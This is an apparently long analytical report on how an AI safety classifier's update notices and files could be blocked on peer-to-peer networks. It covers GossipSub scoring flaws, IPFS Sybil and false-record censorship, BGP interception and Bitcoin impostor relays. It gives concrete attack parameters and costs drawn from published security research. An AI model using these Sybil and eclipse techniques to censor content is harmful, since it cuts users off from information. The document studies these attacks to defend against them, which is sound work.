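An operator who relies on unknown peers can make delivery more likely by identifying and replacing those that fail. GossipSub automates this by having each node score its peers on their behaviour and drop those with low scores.

The simpler alternative is flooding, in which every node sends every new message to all its neighbours. *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2022) describes flooding as the only protocol that guarantees delivery whenever an honest path exists. Flooding uses a lot of bandwidth because nodes receive the same message many times. GossipSub gives up the guarantee to save bandwidth and relies on scoring to make up for the loss.

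### Mesh, gossip and requests

GossipSub sorts messages into topics, and nodes subscribe to the topics they want. For each topic, a node chooses some of its peers as its mesh. Vyzovitis and colleagues aimed for eight mesh peers and allowed between six and twelve. Suppose the publisher announces the replacement classifier in a topic to which the operator subscribes. The notice spreads in four steps:

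1. The publisher sends the full notice to all its peers in the topic, whether or not they are in its mesh, except those with very low scores.
2. Each node that receives the notice for the first time checks it and sends it in full to its own mesh.
3. Once a second, in a routine called the heartbeat, each node tells a random quarter of its peers outside the mesh which messages it has seen in the last three seconds. It sends only the messages' identifiers.
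4. A node that sees an unfamiliar identifier requests the message from the peer that announced it.

Steps 3 and 4 can still deliver the notice if the operator's whole mesh is malicious. Each node announces a message in three rounds, so the chance that an honest peer outside the mesh never announces it to the operator is 0.75³, or 42%. Vyzovitis and colleagues therefore give the chance of receiving a message through gossip as 58%, which applies to an operator with one such peer. The chance rises to 82% with two peers and almost 99% with five.

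### How a node scores its peers

Each node keeps its own score for every peer and does not share it, because malicious nodes could otherwise collude to influence one another's scores. The score of a peer q is

score(q) = min(C, Σₜ wₜ · Σᵢ wᵢ(t) · Pᵢ(t)) + w₅P₅ + w₆P₆ + w₇P₇

The outer sum runs over the topics t, each with a weight wₜ. The inner sum runs over five measures of the peer's behaviour in that topic, P₁, P₂, P₃, P₃b and P₄, each with its own weight. C caps the total credit a peer can earn across all topics, though this cap is optional.

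| Measure | What the node counts | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Time the peer has spent in the mesh | Raises it |
| P₂ | Messages the peer was among the first to deliver | Raises it |
| P₃ | Shortfall in deliveries below a threshold, squared | Lowers it |
| P₃b | Earlier shortfalls and unanswered requests | Lowers it |
| P₄ | Invalid messages | Lowers it |
| P₅ | Anything the application chooses | Either |
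| P₆ | Excess peers at the same internet address, squared | Lowers it |
| P₇ | Breaches of protocol rules, such as rejoining a mesh too soon | Lowers it |

Most of the counts decay, so recent behaviour matters more than old behaviour.

The tests in *Gossipsub-v1.1 Evaluation Report* (Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues, 2020) used a single topic with a weight of 0.25, a delivery threshold of 10 and a P₃ weight of −0.25. A peer that delivered nothing therefore lost 10² × 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 points after a minute in the mesh. Staying in the mesh could earn it at most 2.43 points, and only after an hour, so its score was negative.

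A peer lost almost 25 points for passing on an invalid message, about four times as much as for delivering nothing. This is reasonable, since an honest peer may deliver little because of a slow connection but has no good reason to pass on a message that fails its checks.

The delivery threshold was easy to meet. A peer's delivery count fell by 0.3% at each decay step. If a step lasted one second, a peer could keep its count above 10 by promptly delivering one message every 30 seconds. Publishers in the tests sent 3,600 messages in that time, so the penalty would catch a peer that delivered nothing but not one that withheld nearly every message.

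### What happens to a peer with a low score

A node removes any peer with a negative score from its mesh at the next heartbeat. pkg.go.dev's *GossipSub App Specific Score* describes three lower thresholds with harsher consequences. Below the first (−4,000 in the tests), the node exchanges no gossip with the peer. Below the second (−5,000), it stops sending the peer its own new messages. Below the third (−10,000), it ignores everything the peer sends.

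According to Vyzovitis and colleagues, a peer's score could fall below −4,000 only if the peer sent invalid messages or the application marked it down. A peer that merely withholds messages loses its place in the mesh but remains connected and can try to rejoin after a minute.

A node also uses scores to decide which peers to keep when its mesh grows beyond twelve peers. It keeps the six with the highest scores and fills the remaining places at random, so a crowd of new Sybil identities cannot easily push out honest peers with good records. The node reserves some places for connections it opened itself, because an attacker can connect to a victim more easily than it can make the victim connect to it.

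Sybil identities might still fill a node's mesh and behave just well enough to avoid negative scores. Nodes deal with this through opportunistic grafting. Each node regularly checks the median score in its mesh and, if it is too low, adds two better-scoring peers from outside. These peers may have earned their scores by supplying messages through gossip.

### The tests of 2020

Vyzovitis and colleagues tested GossipSub on more than 5,000 virtual nodes. In most tests, 1,000 honest nodes faced 4,000 Sybil nodes. Each honest node had 20 connections to other honest nodes and an average of 400 to Sybils. A hundred of the honest nodes published a combined 120 messages per second, each 2 KB in size.

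The table shows results from the evaluation report. GossipSub version 1.0 lacks scoring and the other defences that version 1.1 added. Some delays for version 1.0 are approximate readings from graphs.

| Attack | Sybil to honest connections | Delivered by version 1.0 | Longest delay, version 1.0 | Longest delay, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybils drop all messages to and from every node | 20:1 | 99.99% | 17 s | 1.2 s |
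| Sybils surround all publishers | 40:1 | 71% | 13 s | 0.4 s |
| Sybils drop only one publisher's messages | 10:1 | over 99.99% | 12 s | 1.1 s |
| Sybils join at the same time as honest nodes | 20:1 | 98.9% | over 40 s | 4–5 s |
| Sybils behave well for two minutes, then drop everything | 20:1 | 99.5% | over 25 s | 3.5 s |
| Sybils join before honest nodes | 20:1 | 98.9% | 35 s | 4.5 s |

Version 1.1 delivered every message in every test. With version 1.0, one victim can suffer serious harm even when the overall delivery rate is high. When 1,000 Sybils surrounded a single publisher in another test, version 1.0 still delivered 99.7% of all messages. But this publisher sent only 1% of the messages, so if all the losses were its own, about 31% of its deliveries failed.

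The attack on one publisher's messages is the most relevant to safety notices, because an attacker who wants operators to keep using a faulty classifier can block only the notices about it and forward everything else. Vyzovitis and colleagues acknowledge that scoring hardly detects this attack, since the Sybils earn credit for the other messages they forward. In the test, the protected places in each mesh kept most of the Sybils out, and the publisher's messages had other routes because they also spread through gossip and went directly to all its peers.

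Whether version 1.1 was fast enough depends on the deadline, though a few seconds make no difference to the operator. It always met Filecoin's limit of 6 seconds. The evaluation report used a limit of 3 seconds for Ethereum, which some messages missed in the last three attacks in the table, and recommended raising it to 4–5 seconds. A later paper by the same authors uses 12 seconds. It also gives a longest delay of 1.2 seconds for the attack in which Sybils and honest nodes join at the same time, compared with 4–5 seconds in the report, and does not explain the difference.

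The paper also compares GossipSub with the methods of other blockchains. When Sybils attacked every node, GossipSub's longest delay was 0.18 seconds. Bitcoin-style flooding, with 133 connections per node, took over 4 seconds. The method used in the first version of Ethereum, which sends each message to a number of peers equal to the square root of the network's size, took over 11 seconds.

### The claim of immunity

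Vyzovitis and colleagues conclude that GossipSub "stays immune to all considered attacks". They estimate that 4,000 Sybils would cost an attacker about $40,000 a month, at $10 for each rented server with 100 connections.

A government or a large company could afford this, and attacking one operator would be much cheaper. At the same rate, the 1,000 connections used to surround a single publisher would require ten servers, or about $100 a month. The attacker would also need many internet addresses, because GossipSub penalizes peers that share one. When Vyzovitis and colleagues ran 4,000 Sybils in 25 containers with this penalty on, the attack had little effect and the longest delay was 0.8 seconds. They had switched the penalty off in the other tests, which made those tests harder on GossipSub than a real attack might be.

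In the tests that used opportunistic grafting, nodes looked for better peers every 10 seconds. The recommended interval is one minute, so a real mesh might recover more slowly.

More importantly, every honest node had 20 honest neighbours. With that many, practically all honest nodes belong to the connected core calculated earlier, so an honest path existed from the start. The tests are strong evidence that GossipSub can find honest peers among 20 times as many malicious ones, but they provide no evidence about an operator whose peers are all malicious. Such an operator needs new peers, and GossipSub mostly leaves finding them to other software. A node can optionally suggest other peers to one it removes from its mesh, but the tests did not use this option, and malicious nodes could suggest one another.

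### Silence in one topic, good behaviour in the others

Kumar and colleagues took a different approach, in a paper that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They turned GossipSub's written specification into a program that a theorem prover, ACL2s, can reason about. Then they stated four properties that the score should have if it is to identify bad peers:

1. If a peer's score in one topic never rises above zero, its total score eventually falls to zero or below.
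2. Misbehaviour lowers a peer's score.
3. Good behaviour does not lower it.
4. Peers that behave identically receive identical scores.

The third and fourth properties hold under all valid settings. With Ethereum's settings, the prover found counterexamples to the first two.

The first property fails because Ethereum uses many topics and a peer can offset a bad score in one with good scores in others. In one counterexample, a peer earns 22.21, 7.80 and 7.78 points in three topics and loses 4.50 and 25.00 points in two others, where it delivers too few messages. Its total score is 8.29, so its neighbour keeps it in all five meshes, including the two in which it withholds messages.

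The second property fails because of the cap. Another peer earns 59.42 points across its topics, which the cap reduces to 32.72. If it then delivers far fewer blocks, the sum drops to 43.42, which is still above the cap, so the score stays the same.

An attacker can exploit this only up to a point. Ethereum divides some of its traffic among T subnet topics. According to Kumar and colleagues, an attacker that withholds messages in i of them and behaves well in t others keeps a positive score if

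7.2 + 3.2 · t/T > 24.7 · i/T

If the peer behaves well in all other topics, then t = T − i, and the condition becomes i < 0.37T. With 64 subnet topics, it could withhold all messages in 23 of them indefinitely. It could not do this in every topic, because its score would then turn negative.

Kumar and colleagues simulated such attacks on maps of three Ethereum test networks. In one simulation, all four of a victim's neighbours were attackers. The victim received nothing in three chosen topics but still gave all four neighbours positive scores. In another simulation, two attackers cut six victims off from the rest of the network in the chosen topics.

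Filecoin's settings satisfy all four properties even though they set the weights of both delivery penalties to zero, contrary to the specification. A peer that forwards nothing therefore still earns a small positive score for staying in the mesh. The first property concerns peers without a positive score in some topic, so it does not apply to this peer. Filecoin's developers told Kumar and colleagues that they rely on defences in the application instead.

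### How the developers replied

Kumar and colleagues reported their findings to Protocol Labs, which developed GossipSub, and to the Ethereum Foundation. They say both organizations agreed with the results. The Foundation began working on a patch and alerted the maintainers of popular Ethereum programs. The GossipSub developers endorsed the model as a formal specification of their protocol.

MITRE's *CVE-2022-47547* (2022), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in GossipSub 1.1 "as used for Ethereum 2.0". INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47547* (2022) rates the flaw's severity as medium, 5.3 out of 10.

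Kumar and colleagues recommend a score without caps. This would fix the second property but not the first, because good behaviour in one topic could still offset silence in another. A node could prevent this by also removing a peer from the mesh of any topic where its score is negative. But honest peers might then lose their places in topics with little traffic.

### Why the tests missed the flaw

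The 2020 tests used only one topic, so no peer could offset silence in one topic with good behaviour in another. Adding more Sybils or running the tests for longer would not have revealed this problem. Least Authority's *Protocol Labs* describes an outside review of the design and code from June 2020, but Kumar and colleagues say the earlier reviews and tests covered only specific attacks chosen in advance. Both networks also changed their settings after the tests, partly because of the results.

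The theorem prover searches for any combination of counts that violates a property, so nobody has to think of an attack first. Because the properties concern only the score, a counterexample applies to networks of every size and shape. However, the combination may never occur in practice, so Kumar and colleagues had to construct sequences of messages that produce similar situations.

Messages can also still arrive despite a flawed score. A silent peer does little harm if the victim has honest peers in the same mesh or learns of the message through gossip. The simulated victim with four malicious neighbours had neither, and no protocol could have delivered its messages over those connections. The flawed score made this worse because it gave the victim no reason to look for other peers.

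In their workshop slides *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s*, Ankit, Max and colleagues (2023) mention the claim that GossipSub resists Sybil attacks and add "We proved otherwise". That slightly overstates their result. They proved that the score can fail to remove silent peers, which takes away one of several defences. The claim of immunity is also too broad for networks with many topics or few honest connections.

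### Later flaws in GossipSub software

Another Ethereum program, Nimbus, has also had trouble with its settings. The security researcher alpharush (2024) reported that it gave some topics a weight of zero. Nimbus still rejected invalid messages in those topics, but it multiplied the penalty by zero, so the senders lost no points and could keep sending spam.

Two flaws from March 2026 are more dangerous to delivery because they let an attacker crash other nodes. When a node removes a peer from its mesh, it tells the peer how long to wait before rejoining. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33040* (2026) describes how an attacker could crash a node running the Rust version of GossipSub by sending it a waiting time so large that the number overflowed. Version 0.49.3 fixed this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026) describes a similar overflow in the code that handles the end of the waiting period, which version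 0.49.4 fixed.

The attacker did not have to log in or earn a good score. If most honest relays ran the vulnerable version, an attacker could have crashed them and left the operator connected mainly to malicious ones. The advisories concern only the Rust implementation, so a network whose nodes run several independent implementations would be less exposed.

### Sending notices by gossip

A notice about the replacement classifier could contain its version number, the hash of the signed manifest, a date and a signature. These would fit easily in the 2 KB messages used in the tests.

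The classifier itself is too large to send through GossipSub. A node that passes a 500 MB message to eight mesh peers has to upload 4 GB, which takes over five minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and the message must make several hops to cross the network. For a 130 GB model, each hop would take 23 hours. By default, nodes store full messages for only five heartbeats, or five seconds, so a peer that requested a large file slightly late would not get it.

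The short storage time also means that an operator whose machine is offline for a minute can miss a notice completely, because peers stop advertising it after a few seconds. Scoring is less useful for rare messages. Kumar and colleagues note that GossipSub's designers assume applications publish frequently. If a publisher sends one notice a month, a peer that withholds it looks the same as a peer that had nothing to deliver.

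The publisher could solve both problems by sending a signed notice of the current version every hour, even if nothing has changed. An operator who missed one notice would get the next. A relay hiding a new version would have to withhold every later notice too, which would lower its score, given a suitable threshold and slow decay. But if the publisher's server failed, honest peers would also have nothing to deliver, and nodes might start dropping them.

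Such a network might not need GossipSub. A node that flooded an hourly 2 KB notice to 133 peers, as many as in the Bitcoin-style test, would upload only about 190 MB a month, so saving bandwidth hardly matters. Flooding would also guarantee delivery wherever an honest path exists. GossipSub is a better choice if the notices share a network with much heavier traffic. The operator could then use GossipSub's option for explicit peering agreements, under which a node stays connected to named peers and exchanges every message with them regardless of the mesh. Relays run by the publisher would be obvious choices for these peers.

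### Sending the file another way

The file has to travel by a second channel, such as a BitTorrent swarm, a group of trusted relays or IPFS. An attacker can then choose which channel to block. If the notice has a 99% chance of arriving and the file independently has a 95% chance, the operator gets both about 94% of the time.

Failing to deliver the notice is worse than failing to deliver the file. An operator who receives only the notice knows that the classifier is out of date and can switch it off or contact the publisher. Without the notice, the operator is in the same position as in a freeze, even if thousands of peers have the replacement. It therefore makes sense to devote more resources to delivering the notice, which also takes much less bandwidth to send over many routes.

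A second channel can also be a backup for the first. Base, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, uses GossipSub 1.1 to spread new blocks quickly, but its nodes treat these blocks as provisional and give priority to the data recorded on Ethereum. If gossip fails, the nodes can still get the data from Ethereum, though later. A version counter like the one in INTELLECT-2 could give the operator a similar backup.

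The 94% estimate also assumes the two channels use different peers. If the operator's eight peers supply both the notices and the file, an attacker who controls all eight can block both.

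## IPFS: hiding a file that nobody can forge

An attacker who controls the index of which peers have a file can block the file without controlling any of the operator's peers. Researchers have studied this attack most closely in IPFS. Downloaders there can detect any forgery by checking the file against its content address, but the index entries that lead to the file have no comparable protection.

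Suppose the publisher puts the replacement classifier on IPFS and sends operators its content address in a signed notice. The operators then know exactly which file to fetch, but still have to find a machine that has it.

### From content address to holder

A file's content address in IPFS is the root of a hash tree over its chunks, and each network node derives its identifier from its public key. IPFS turns both the address and the identifier into 256-bit numbers.

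To find the distance between a file and a node, IPFS compares their two numbers bit by bit, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and reads the result as a binary number. In a toy network with four-bit numbers, the address 1011 is at a distance of 0001, or 1, from node 1010 and 1000, or 8, from node 0011. Of two nodes, the one that shares more leading bits with an address is always nearer to it.

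The 20 nodes nearest to the classifier's address store its provider records, which name the machines that hold it. The operator's search has four steps:

1. The operator's node asks the peers it is already connected to, usually about 300, whether they have the file.
2. If none of them does, it asks the nearest nodes it knows for nodes that are nearer still, and repeats this until it reaches the nearest ones. It asks every node along the way for provider records.
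3. It looks up the network address of a holder named in a record, connects to it and downloads the file.
4. It checks the file against the content address.

The first step is often enough for popular files. If 1% of all nodes had the classifier, the chance that none of 300 random peers had it would be 5%. But if only ten of 13,000 nodes had it, that chance would be 79%, so an operator who wants a newly released file usually depends on the index.

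The hash check in the fourth step protects the file but not the search for it. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* points out that nobody authenticates provider records and that a malicious node can return a false record or none at all.

### Forty-five identities around one address

In that paper, Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues exploited this weakness with Sybil identities that surround a file's address and discard its records. Each node generates its own key, so an attacker can keep generating keys until enough of the resulting identifiers are near that address.

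With 45 Sybils, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Twenty would be enough if every search found exactly the 20 nearest nodes, but searches return slightly different sets, and some reach an honest node. Generating 45 suitable identities took less than 12 seconds and about $0.0005 worth of computing, even for a simulated network of 30,000 nodes.

A smaller network makes this easier, because the nearest honest node is usually further from the address. Sridhar and colleagues cite a study that found about 25,000 online IPFS nodes. A source code comment in *sc-network 0.57.0*, a program component that publishes records to IPFS, gives 6,500 reachable peers in November 2025, though the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

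If the Sybils are in place before anyone publishes a record, no honest node near the address receives one, and the file is hidden from the start. If they arrive later, honest nodes keep the old records for up to 48 hours, so hiding the file can take that long. In a test on the live network, 30% of searches failed as soon as the attack began, and every search failed after 48 hours.

Keeping records indefinitely would remove this deadline, but nodes would gradually fill up. The comment in *sc-network 0.57.0* estimates that each node already stores records for about 800,000 addresses.

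The $4 attack cost given in the paper's introduction is too low for the current software. The Sybils ran on a rented machine at $0.16 per hour, so waiting 48 hours for the old records to expire costs $7.68. The $4 figure may be based on older versions, in which records expired after 24 hours. Hiding the classifier for another 30 days would bring the total to about $123.

Requiring a computational puzzle for each new identity would add little to the cost of the attack. In a network of 13,000 nodes, roughly one random identifier in 13,000 is nearer to a given address than every honest node, so finding 45 takes about 585,000 attempts. If each attempt used one second of processor time, the extra cost would be about $6.50 at the same rental price. Douceur argues that puzzles can only limit the number of false identities, and that limit gives little protection here because the attacker needs so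 few.

The publisher can gain some time by storing the records before it announces the address. The attacker then has to wait for the records to expire, so an operator who searches within the first few hours will probably still find the file. If the publisher instead announces the address a day before the release, the attacker has time to get into position.

Sridhar and colleagues took care not to harm anyone on the live network. They reported the problem in June 2021 to Protocol Labs, the company that created IPFS, and attacked only random files they had published themselves. Their Sybils answered normally when asked about any other file.

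### Testing whether the nearest nodes are too near

The attack leaves a trace, because the 20 nearest nodes are much nearer than chance would predict. Honest nodes have random identifiers, so half of them share no leading bits with a given address, a quarter share exactly one, an eighth share exactly two, and so on.

In a network of 10,240 honest nodes, an average of 20 share at least nine bits with the address. About ten of these share exactly nine, five share exactly ten, and the remaining five share more. The operator can compare these expected numbers with the nodes it actually finds, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

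D = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

Here x is the number of shared bits, p(x) is the fraction of nodes expected to have that number, and q(x) is the fraction observed. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The table shows three invented cases.

| Leading bits shared with the address | Expected nodes | Ordinary address | Only Sybils | Sybils mixed with honest nodes |
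|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 or more | 2.5 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Divergence, D | 0 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.46 |

For the ordinary address, D is 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.5) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.125) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.125), or about 0.01. If all 20 nodes share at least twelve bits, only one term remains, ln(1/0.125), or 2.08. The real test calculates the expected proportions more precisely, because the 20 nearest nodes sometimes include one that shares fewer than nine bits.

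Sridhar and colleagues set the test to raise an alarm when D is above 0.94. With this threshold, the test missed 0.81% of attacks and raised an alarm for 4.4% of addresses not under attack. Most of the attacks it missed had also failed to hide the file.

An alarm on its own is weak evidence of an attack. If one address in 10,000 is under attack, checking all 10,000 produces about 440 false alarms and one true one. The false alarms would be a serious problem if nodes banned suspected Sybils, but Sridhar and colleagues use an alarm only to trigger a wider search.

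### Searching a region instead of the nearest 20

The wider search works because an attacker can add identities near an address but cannot remove the honest ones. A node contacts every node in a region large enough to contain about 20 honest ones, rather than only the 20 nearest nodes. In the example with 10,240 nodes, this region covers all identifiers that share at least the first nine bits with the address. If an attacker adds 45 Sybils to the region, it contains about 65 nodes, and the 20 or so honest ones still receive the record.

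To choose the region, a node needs a rough estimate of the network's size. It looks up random addresses and measures how far away their nearest nodes are. In a network of N nodes, the 20th nearest node to an address is on average 20/(N + 1) of the address space away, so an average distance of 0.002 suggests about 10,000 nodes. A few dozen Sybils around one file can hardly distort this estimate. An attacker would need about as many Sybils as there are nodes in the network.

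In tests with 45 Sybils on the live network, only 0.44% of downloaders could find the file without the defence, while all could with it. Searches with the defence took up to nine times as many lookups as normal, but the first record arrived after 0.7 seconds on average. The defence assumes that each honest node has at least one honest peer, so it cannot help an operator whose only peers are the attacker's nodes.

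### False records that end the search early

An attacker can place some Sybils near the address while staying below the threshold of 0.94. In the last column of the table, half of the nodes are suspiciously near the address, but the divergence is only 0.46. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat placed as many Sybils as possible without raising an alarm, and could take 14 of the 20 nearest places on average.

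The test also ignores differences in distance between nodes that share the same number of bits, so a Sybil slightly nearer than an honest node can replace it among the nearest 20 without changing the result.

With 14 Sybils, six honest nodes still receive the publisher's record, so the Sybils cannot hide the file just by not responding. Instead, they return false records that name holders who do not exist. Kubo, the main IPFS program, stops searching once it has ten records, and a single node can send ten at once. If the operator's node reaches a Sybil before any of the six honest nodes, the search ends with ten useless records.

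The Sybils have corrupted only the information about where the classifier is stored, but the operator still cannot download it, just as if every holder had refused to send it.

De Moura Netto and colleagues tested the attack for 15 days on five files of their own, with a publisher that used the defence from Sridhar and colleagues. Nearly half of the searches failed by the end of the second day, and about 80% failed from the tenth day on. The attack took time to become fully effective because nodes prefer long-standing connections and were slow to add the Sybils to their routing tables.

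The downloaders in this test ran ordinary Kubo, without the wider search that the defence includes for them. This probably made little difference, because that search starts only after an alarm and the Sybils were placed to avoid triggering one.

The danger may be lower than the 80% figure suggests for an operator who can wait. The testers counted a search as failed if it found nothing within 30 seconds, but Kubo repeats an interrupted search every minute. They also restarted their downloaders every hour. If each restart gave an independent 18% chance of success, the operator would find the classifier within 12 hours about 91% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the same Sybils would be present at each restart.

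### SR-DHT-Store: a defence without an alarm

De Moura Netto and colleagues concluded that a defence should not depend on detecting the attack. In their alternative, SR-DHT-Store, the publisher's node always sends the record to every node it finds within a certain distance of the address. It sets this distance to include about 20 honest nodes.

To estimate the distance, a node asks ten others for the nodes nearest to them and averages the results, then refines the estimate during its normal lookups. Distance is more precise than a count of shared bits because each additional bit halves the region. In a network of about 13,000 nodes, a region defined by nine shared bits contains 26 honest nodes and one defined by ten contains 13, while a distance can be set to include 20.

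SR-DHT-Store contacts fewer nodes to publish a record than the earlier defence does. An established node contacts about 44 others, compared with 42 for an ordinary lookup, and the number is the same during an attack. With the earlier defence, it contacts about 50 normally and 115 during an attack. A node that has just joined contacts 55 others with SR-DHT-Store and at least 484 with the earlier defence, which has to estimate the network's size first.

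Storing the record more widely was enough to defeat Sybils that stay silent, but it did little against false records, which can still end the search early. De Moura Netto and colleagues therefore tested it together with two changes to the downloader's search. One has the downloader collect more records before it stops. The other runs three searches along separate paths and keeps their results apart, so a Sybil on one path cannot affect the others.

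| Defence against false records | Searches that found the file |
|---|---|
| Detection and region-based queries | 18% |
| SR-DHT-Store alone | 28% |
| SR-DHT-Store, search stops at 50 records | 88% |
| SR-DHT-Store, search stops at 200 records | 100% |
| SR-DHT-Store, three separate search paths | 100% |

Each Sybil can send ten false records, so a limit of 50 records still fails when a downloader meets five Sybils early in the search. Fourteen Sybils can send only 140 records, so they cannot reach a limit of 200. Raising the limit adds almost no overhead when there is no attack, but during one, each Sybil's records can lead to ten more lookups for holders that don't exist. Searching along separate paths increases the number of nodes contacted from about 22 to 56.

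These results are encouraging, but they come from only 25 searches for each combination that included SR-DHT-Store. Even if the searches were independent, 25 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%. The attack was also designed to evade the earlier test. SR-DHT-Store has no alarm to avoid, so an attacker could use more Sybils than the tests covered. Twenty Sybils could together send 200 records.

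### Would signing the records help?

Since unsigned records are the weak point, it seems natural to sign them. The result depends on who signs.

If each holder signs its own record, an attacker can no longer publish records in the name of an honest holder. But it can still create new identities and sign a record for each one with that identity's own key, and all these signatures will be valid. Requiring signatures would hardly slow the attack down. De Moura Netto and colleagues could generate a key pair in just over a millionth of a second, so the keys for 140 false records would take them less than a thousandth of a second.

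Having the publisher sign the records is more useful. The operator already has the publisher's key, so its software could ignore any record without the publisher's signature and exclude it from the count that ends the search. False records would then only add checking time. The Sybils could still discard genuine records, so the publisher would still have to store them widely enough to reach honest nodes. The Sybils could also return old records for machines that have since gone offline, so the records would need expiry dates.

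The drawback is that volunteers cannot become holders automatically. Any IPFS node that downloads a file normally becomes a holder for a day or two, which adds copies as demand grows. With signed records, the publisher would have to approve each new holder, or the operator would have to accept unsigned records after trying the signed ones.

A simpler arrangement would let operators find the file without relying on the index. The publisher could list the network addresses of several holders in the signed notice that contains the content address. At 100 bytes each, 20 addresses would take only 2 KB. This would not add a new way to fail, because an operator who never receives the notice doesn't know which file to look for. The operator could try the listed holders first and use the index if they were offline.

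Even without signatures, the operator can reduce the damage by treating records with suspicion. Sridhar and colleagues had already foreseen that Sybils might return many false records, and suggested that a downloader first try only one record from each index node and prefer records from nodes in different parts of the internet. An attacker running all its Sybils on one rented machine would then have little influence on which holders the downloader tries first.

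### Blocking the way to a known holder

A correct list of holders is useful only if the operator can reach them. *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (Matter and Tran, 2025) examines attackers who control one of the roughly 77,000 networks that make up the internet. These networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and nobody fully verifies the announcements. A malicious network can falsely announce a good route to a holder, attract the traffic and drop it. It can also drop traffic that would pass through it anyway.

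This attack also works by corrupting location data, and signing such data has only partly protected the internet. RPKI uses cryptography to tie each block of internet addresses to the network that owns it, which stops an attacker from posing as the owner. But it does not stop an attacker from naming the true owner and falsely claiming to be on the route to it.

In simulations based on 3,000 pieces of IPFS content, a single malicious network could block 75% of them for more than 57% of downloaders, but only 0.5–8% of them for everyone. The attack was this effective because many files have few holders, and those holders often use the same large cloud companies. Falsely announcing 62 blocks of addresses achieved more than 70% of the full effect.

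Matter and Tran estimate that the necessary resources cost a few thousand dollars a month, which is far more than 45 Sybils cost but affordable for a government. Their main remedy is to have all nodes help store copies of one another's content, which reduced the share of downloaders an attacker could block to about 20%. A publisher could get some of the same protection by running nodes that hold the classifier at several unrelated hosting companies.

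### What current IPFS software includes

Sridhar and colleagues expected the next release of the library that IPFS uses for its index to include their defence. But de Moura Netto and colleagues report that the developers had not merged it by Kubo version 0.33.0, and that the original attack still worked against that version. NVD's *CVE-2023-26248 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists only IPFS versions up to 0.18.1 as affected, probably because that was the current version when the entry was created.

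More recent documentation gives no sign that this has changed. libp2p (2026) describes version 0.43.0, from October 2026. That version can estimate the size of the network, but it uses the estimate to publish records faster, and it has no option for detecting Sybils or storing records across a region. The software could contain a defence that has no setting, but such a large change would probably appear in the documentation.

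The library limits how many peers from the same range of internet addresses a node keeps in its routing table, to three according to De Moura Netto and colleagues. The limit makes it harder to surround a node, but it does not apply to the nodes that a search encounters, so one machine can still run all the Sybils around a file.

According to libp2p, programs that use the library can already make a search run to completion, rather than end early, by setting the number of holders they want to zero. An update program for safety classifiers could use this setting, although it would then have to try a potentially long list of false holders. The publisher would also still have to store the records where honest nodes can return them.

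Another recent change might make wider storage easier. The library can now group the records it publishes by region of the address space, and Shipyard, the team that releases Kubo, mentions a "Sweep provider" in its release notes. Software that already visits a whole region could presumably send a record to every node in it with little extra work, but the documentation does not describe this as a defence against Sybils.

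### Attacks outside research

There is no public evidence that anyone has used either Sybil attack against other people's files. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-26248* (2024) includes an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", rates the severity as medium (5.3 out of 10), and classifies the attack as automatable.

The actual censorship was cruder. During the 2017 Catalan referendum, a voting app used IPFS to get around its removal from app stores. According to Matter and Tran, the Spanish government blocked the domain of a public gateway, a website that fetches IPFS files for people who don't run their own node. People who did could still use the network. As long as most users depend on public gateways, a government that can block them has little need for Sybils.

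The lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance, because a hidden file looks like a file that nobody holds. Public monitoring could help. ProbeLab, which measures peer-to-peer networks, publishes the number of peers in each region of the address space and treats an unusually crowded region as a possible problem. Monitors would have to look at small regions to notice 45 Sybils, which would more than triple the number of nodes in a region that normally contains 20 but add less than 5% to one that contains 1,000.

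## Bitcoin relays that pretend to share a policy

The Sybil attacks on IPFS were research experiments, but in Bitcoin people have openly used impostor relays to try to stop certain messages. Both sides have explained their reasoning in public.

Bitcoin transactions are signed, so a relay cannot alter a payment without invalidating it. Nodes pass transactions on until they reach miners, who collect them into blocks. Each node's relay policy determines which valid transactions it forwards. Libre Relay, a version of the standard program Bitcoin Core maintained by Peter Todd, forwards many transactions that other nodes refuse. These transactions go no further if all of a node's neighbours refuse them, so a Libre Relay node sets a flag that announces its policy and opens four extra connections to nodes with the same flag.

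Garbageman, by the developer Chris Guida, exploits this flag. It lets nodes running Bitcoin Knots, a program with stricter rules, impersonate Libre Relay nodes and discard the transactions they receive, according to the project's programming contest page (bitcoin++, *garbageman*). In *Censorship Resistant Transaction Relay*, a message to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Todd (2025) adds that Garbageman keeps track of the transactions it has discarded and still announces them to its peers, which makes it harder to detect.

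### Spam or censorship

Most of the disputed transactions store data, such as images or records of new tokens. Every node keeps a list of unspent coins, and in the same thread Guida (2025) blames a wave of tokens in 2023 and 2024 for expanding it from 5 GB to 12 GB. He says the larger list raised the cost of adequate hardware from $100 to $250, and that such waves keep fees high for months and crowd out ordinary payments.

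Guida argues that Bitcoin's basic rules cannot define what counts as a payment, so relay policy has to protect Bitcoin's use as money. He rejects the word "censorship" because Garbageman is meant to make some types of transaction slower and more expensive without blocking anyone completely. He also denies that his nodes advertise anything false, since no official document defines the flag. Todd replies that usage determines what a flag means. Todd has the better argument on this point, because Garbageman works only if Libre Relay nodes interpret the flag in the usual way.

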